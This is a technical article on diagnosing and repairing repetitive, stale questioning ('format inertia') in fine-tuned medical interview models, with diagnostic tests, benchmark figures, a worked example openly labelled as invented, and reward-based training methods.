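
There appears to be no validated test for format inertia. The tests below come from separate studies of different failures, and nobody has validated them as a sequence. They can still narrow down the cause, which matters because a repair for one failure can make another worse.

A single complaint may describe several failures. A developer on OpenAI's developer forum describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on about 60 Korean examples to give them a particular style and persona. Unlike the original models, the fine-tuned models drifted out of context, gave nonsensical answers, fell into loops, stuck to the old topic after the subject changed, and mimicked patterns from the training data.

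The loops could be decoding loops. Sticking to an old topic looks more like a model copying its own earlier turns, and the mimicry could come from a learned template. The nonsensical answers fit none of these explanations and suggest damage to a more general ability. Format inertia might explain the old topics and the mimicry, but the developer doesn't say whether the answers with those two problems were otherwise well formed.

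One person replied by asking whether the training conversations were as long as the chats that went wrong, which is close to Lim and colleagues' explanation. They also recommended weaker training and trying an earlier checkpoint. Another person found that fine-tuned models do worse at the default high temperature. Lowering the temperature might reduce the nonsense but would tend to make loops worse.

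### Seven tests

The tests run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

1. **Plot the format and content scores by turn.** An average over whole interviews can hide a late drop.
2. **Compare each question with earlier ones by the fact it asks for.** Comparing only the wording would miss most reworded repeats.
3. **Run the starting model on the same histories.** At turn 10, both models continue from the same nine questions and answers. If the starting model asks something new and useful, the patient still had something to tell, and the transcript alone doesn't explain the repeat.
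4. **Raise the temperature.** Generate the same turn again at several settings and count repeated facts, because a higher temperature may only change the wording.
5. **Sample many answers to one prompt.** A hundred opening questions for the same patient show whether the model always starts the same way. A hundred questions at turn 10 show how strongly it favours a stale one. To find out whether the questions depend on the patient, which the entropy identity treats separately from variety, the patient's answers have to change too.
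6. **Replace the history with a short summary.** The summary should contain everything the patient has said and none of the model's questions. The starting model needs the same test.
7. **Retrain briefly on rare cases.** A fast recovery suggests that the skill was still there, if a control model that never had it improves more slowly.

The table lists the results to expect from each failure. Published results, often on a different task, support the predictions marked with a check, and the rest are inferences.

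| Test | Format inertia | Conversational inertia | General decline in long conversations | Forgetting | Decoding loop | Mode collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores by turn | content falls late ✓, format holds | results worsen as history grows ✓ | quality falls ✓, format may too | content may be low from the start | one output runs to the length limit ✓ | both may stay high |
| Facts asked | answered facts return ✓ | recent moves or questions return ✓ | several kinds of error ✓ | wrong or irrelevant questions | one string repeats within an output ✓ | no repeats within an interview |
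| Starting model, same histories | asks something new | also copies ✓ | also declines ✓ | does better ✓ | could go either way | gives more varied answers ✓ |
| Higher temperature | unknown | copying persists ✓ | little help | no recovery | usually fewer loops ✓ | somewhat more variety ✓ |
| Many samples | stale questions dominate late turns | samples echo this history | good and bad answers mixed ✓ | mostly poor answers | some samples may escape | nearly the same answer each time ✓ |
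| Summary | helps if the transcript is the trigger | helps ✓ | helps ✓ | little change | little change | little change |
| Brief retraining | fast recovery if the skill is hidden | unknown | unknown | fast recovery if the knowledge survives ✓ | unknown | unknown |

Only two predictions for format inertia have direct support, both from Lim and colleagues. Researchers have studied the other failures more. A model can have two failures at once, so a result that fits one column doesn't rule out the others.

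### How to count a redundant question

Comparing questions by the fact they ask for requires a rule for what counts as a repeat. Zhu and colleagues published one in November 2026 with TeleMedBench. It works on a conversation split into single questions and answers. A question is redundant only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It asks for a specific fact.
- The patient clearly answered a question about the same fact in an earlier turn.
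- The patient has since said nothing that could have changed the answer.
- The doctor gives no reason for asking again, such as wanting to confirm a detail.

The turn-10 question about when the headache started meets all four. It wouldn't if the patient had answered "I'm not sure" at turn 4, or had since said the pain went away and came back. Some cases still need judgement. If the patient has said "yesterday", a question about the exact hour could count as asking for the same fact or a new one.

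By this rule, few consultations with current models contain a redundant question. The share was about 2% for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 5% for Qwen4-Max and 10% for Grok 4.7. The highest was 13%, for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, which also asked more questions than GPT-6 Astra, averaging 26.7 per consultation compared with 13.5. If every flagged consultation contained exactly one repeat, MiniMax's model would still repeat itself about three times as often per question, with about 0.5 repeats per 100 questions compared with 0.15 for GPT-6 Astra.

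These averages are more reliable than the verdicts on individual consultations. Zhu and colleagues scored the same conversations three times, and the average rates hardly changed. For Gemini 4 Argon, the judge flagged 3.6% of consultations on average but changed its verdict at least once on 6.2% of them. Each of those was flagged in at least one of the three runs, so they account for at least 2.1 of the 3.6 points, and at most 1.5% of consultations were flagged every time. A developer can use the rule to compare models but should read an individual consultation before concluding that it failed.

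A model that rarely repeats questions can still conduct a poor interview. *AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on simulated patients built from hospital records. Repetitive questioning ranged from about 1% of cases for GPT-5.5 to 52% for HuatuoGPT-o1. Yet GPT-5.5 failed to ask about past medical history in 93% of cases, compared with 62% for HuatuoGPT-o1. HuatuoGPT-o1 also scored 4.43 out of 5 for questioning skill, so a general rating can be high even when about half the interviews contain repeats.

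### Why scoring answers one at a time can miss a decline

In *One Token Away from Collapse* (April 2026), Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues found that a judge shown only one answer at a time can miss most of a drop in quality. They asked models ordinary questions with small restrictions, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the". Banning commas shortened the average answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 685 tokens to 297.

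GPT-4o-mini's ratings of answer quality fell by an average of 3.5% across eight restrictions when it scored each answer separately, but by 23.4% when it compared restricted and unrestricted answers side by side. Separate scoring therefore detected only about 15% of the loss. A ban on lists did not change the separate scores but lowered the paired ones by 12.9%.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues explain that the shorter answers were still accurate and well written, and that the judge had no fuller answer to compare them with when scoring them separately. Part of the gap may also come from the two methods measuring different qualities. The separate scores included clarity, which a short answer can easily have, while the paired scores covered comprehensiveness and usefulness.

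The study suggests a weakness in monitoring, though it didn't test format inertia. A stale interview question is also well written, and a judge that isn't given the earlier turns can't detect that it is stale. Lim and colleagues' judge was given the conversation and asked "does this draw out anything new?", which is more definite than asking for a mark out of ten. But a true-or-false verdict gives an excellent question the same score as a barely useful one, so it could miss a decline from the first to the second.

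Developers could add a paired comparison. For a sample of long interviews, they would show the judge the history and two possible next questions, one from the fine-tuned model and one from the starting model, in random order. Both questions should have the same layout, or the judge may prefer the tidier one. If the judge prefers the fine-tuned model's questions much less than half the time late in interviews, the model's content has declined, even if the separate scores have not fallen.

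### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer fine-tunes an interview model on data in which only 3% of questions come from turn 9 or later. The developer runs 200 simulated interviews of 12 turns each at temperature zero.

| Turns | Format score | Content score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 97% | 92% |
| 5–8 | 97% | 86% |
| 9–12 | 96% | 61% |

The last four turns contain 800 questions, of which 312 fail on content. Of these, 234 are about a fact the patient has already given, and the other 78 are new but irrelevant. Only 40 of the 234 repeats match an earlier question word for word, so a search for identical questions would miss 83% of them.

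These results fit format inertia, but the model could also be copying its earlier turns as any model might, or the patients could have nothing left to tell. To check, the developer takes the 200 histories up to the end of turn 9 and has both the fine-tuned model and the starting model write the next question. The fine-tuned model repeats itself in 60 cases and the starting model in 14, a difference of 23 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of about 7. The starting model's question draws out new information in 160 cases, so most patients still had something to tell.

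Raising the temperature to 1 reduces the fine-tuned model's repeats only from 60 to 48, so the repeated questions were probably more than slightly likelier than the alternatives. A hundred opening questions for one patient cover nine topics, so severe mode collapse is unlikely.

When a summary replaces the transcript, the fine-tuned model's repeats fall from 60 to 18, while the starting model's fall only from 14 to 12. The developer then briefly retrains the fine-tuned model on 100 long non-medical conversations. Given the full medical transcripts again, the retrained model repeats itself in 22 cases.

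The model most likely has format inertia and retains most of its interviewing skill, but has trouble using it after a long transcript. The developer could start by supplying a summary at each turn, then rebalance the training data for a more lasting repair. If the starting model had repeated itself in 55 of the 200 cases, the fine-tuning data would be a much less likely cause.

### Matching the repair to the result

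| Result | Repair to try first |
|---|---|
| Only the fine-tuned model repeats itself, and late turns are rare in its data | rebalance the data |
| Both models repeat themselves on the same histories, though the patient has more to tell | clear the history and keep a summary of the answers |
| Good questions return after brief retraining | keep the retrained model, if its format still holds |
| The model repeats a string within one output | raise the temperature or add a repetition penalty |
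| Neither model can find anything useful left to ask | let the model end the interview |
| Interviews are alike, but their questions are useful | possibly none |

Of these, only rebalancing has been tested on format inertia. If the format itself seems to crowd out content, the model can also write the question freely and format it in a second step. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tried something similar with two of their restrictions. Llama's answers kept 49% of their original length when the restriction applied from the start, and 96% when the model answered freely and then rewrote the answer.

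### Rewarding questions that find something new

Reinforcement learning and preference training can reward a model for asking something new, which supervised fine-tuning cannot do. Two medical systems from this year are trained this way.

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Note2Chat*, turned hospital discharge notes into practice interviews. Each note provides a list of findings that a good interview should uncover. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the practice interviews, then on its own best interviews with a simulated patient. In one version, they then rewarded the model turn by turn:

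reward for a question = 1 if it uncovers a new relevant finding, otherwise 0

reward for a diagnosis = share of findings uncovered × (1 − rank/5)

Rank is the position of the correct diagnosis in the model's list of five, and the reward is zero if the diagnosis isn't on the list. The researchers generated ten responses at each turn and trained the model to prefer the one with the highest reward over the one with the lowest. Before each response, this version also wrote a hidden summary of the patient's answers and a plan.

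A second version received one reward for the whole interview, based on the findings and the diagnosis, with a penalty for length. The table shows both versions' results on 500 test patients, before and after the reward training.

| Model | Findings per 100 turns | Share of findings uncovered | Correct diagnosis ranked first | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.0 | 15.7% | 38.8% | 10.3 |
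| Turn-by-turn version, before reward | 45.8 | 44.8% | 60.8% | 20.5 |
| Turn-by-turn version, after reward | 54.5 | 46.2% | 70.0% | 17.3 |
| Whole-interview version, before reward | 50.1 | 39.2% | 62.8% | 15.8 |
| Whole-interview version, after reward | 41.8 | 55.4% | 62.0% | 27.5 |

Rewarding each turn made the interviews shorter and more productive. Rewarding the whole interview uncovered more findings in total, but the model asked many more questions and more of them were wasted. For format inertia, the turn-by-turn reward looks better because a stale question earns no reward, even when the rest of the interview is good.

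It doesn't guarantee that repeats will stop, though. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the patient reports chest pain "since yesterday". The turn-by-turn model records this in its summary and then asks when the pain started. This time the simulated patient says about four days ago. The question would probably count as redundant under Zhu and colleagues' rule, but the reward might treat the different answer as a new finding.

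*MIND* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) penalises repeated questions directly. Its system conducts psychiatric interviews of up to ten turns and sorts patients into four broad categories. At each turn, it lists what the patient has reported, which diagnostic checks are still open and which diagnoses remain possible. The model also earns rewards for questions that close an open check, for sound reasoning and for a correct final category.

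The system checks each question before sending it. If the question is a repeat, the system tells the model what was wrong and lets it try once more. If the second attempt also fails, the system can substitute a question from a bank built from its training cases. A developer could add this kind of check to an existing interview model without retraining it.

MIND had a repetition score of 8.0, compared with 12.1 for the strongest competing system, and resolved more of the open checks. With one simulated patient program, it chose the right category in 69.0% of cases, 8.8 percentage points more than the best competitor. With another, it led by 7.3 points.

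The reward for closing checks seems to account for only part of this. Accuracy with the first program fell from 69.0% to 66.5% without that reward, and to 67.1% without the substitute questions. Li and colleagues credit most of the improvement to using the same organised record for both the model's decisions and its rewards. In their comparison, reinforcement learning on the raw transcript reached 63.4%. Adding retrieved notes raised this to 66.0%, and the shared record raised it to 68.2%, so the notes helped at least as much as the shared record. These comparisons measured accuracy, so they don't show which part reduced the repeats.

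The record can also be wrong. Two medically trained reviewers checked 100 turns and found 77.4% of its fields fully correct. If the record misses an answer, the system may treat the question as unanswered and ask it again.

Both methods require far more resources than rebalancing a dataset. Zhou and colleagues used notes from 4,972 patients, about 96,000 turn-level preference pairs and a server with eight Nvidia H200 processors. Li and colleagues used 1,600 psychiatric records, eight A100 processors and another language model to score the reasoning. Both groups also needed simulated patients. Neither group started with a model known to have format inertia, so these methods are promising but unproven repairs for it.

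### Letting the model end the interview

Lim and colleagues' prompt gave the model no way to stop, whereas Note2Chat's turn-by-turn reward lets it end the interview with a diagnosis when that scores higher than asking another question.

Suppose the model has uncovered half the findings and would rank the correct diagnosis first. If ranks start at 1, a diagnosis earns 0.5 × (1 − 1/5) = 0.4 points. If only the next reward counts, another question is worth asking when it has more than a 40% chance of uncovering something new. A question that is certain to be stale earns nothing, so ending the interview is better.

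Allowing a model to stop isn't enough by itself. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B could end the interview at any point, and it stopped after about ten turns with only 16% of the findings. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B stopped after about two turns and uncovered almost nothing. Li and colleagues also allowed early diagnoses but left the problem of when to stop for later work.

A pre-consultation model doesn't diagnose, so it needs a different stopping condition. One option is a checklist of what the doctor needs to know about that complaint. The interview would end once the patient has answered every item or said they don't know. A turn limit would still be useful in case the model never completes the list.

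Stopping early can also make the content score misleading. If 9 of 12 questions are useful, the score is 75%. If the model stops after six useful questions, the score rises to 100%, but the doctor gets less information. Developers should also count the total number of facts collected. In Mohamed and colleagues' tests, models stalled before discovering most of the patient's details, and ending those interviews sooner would only have hidden the problem.
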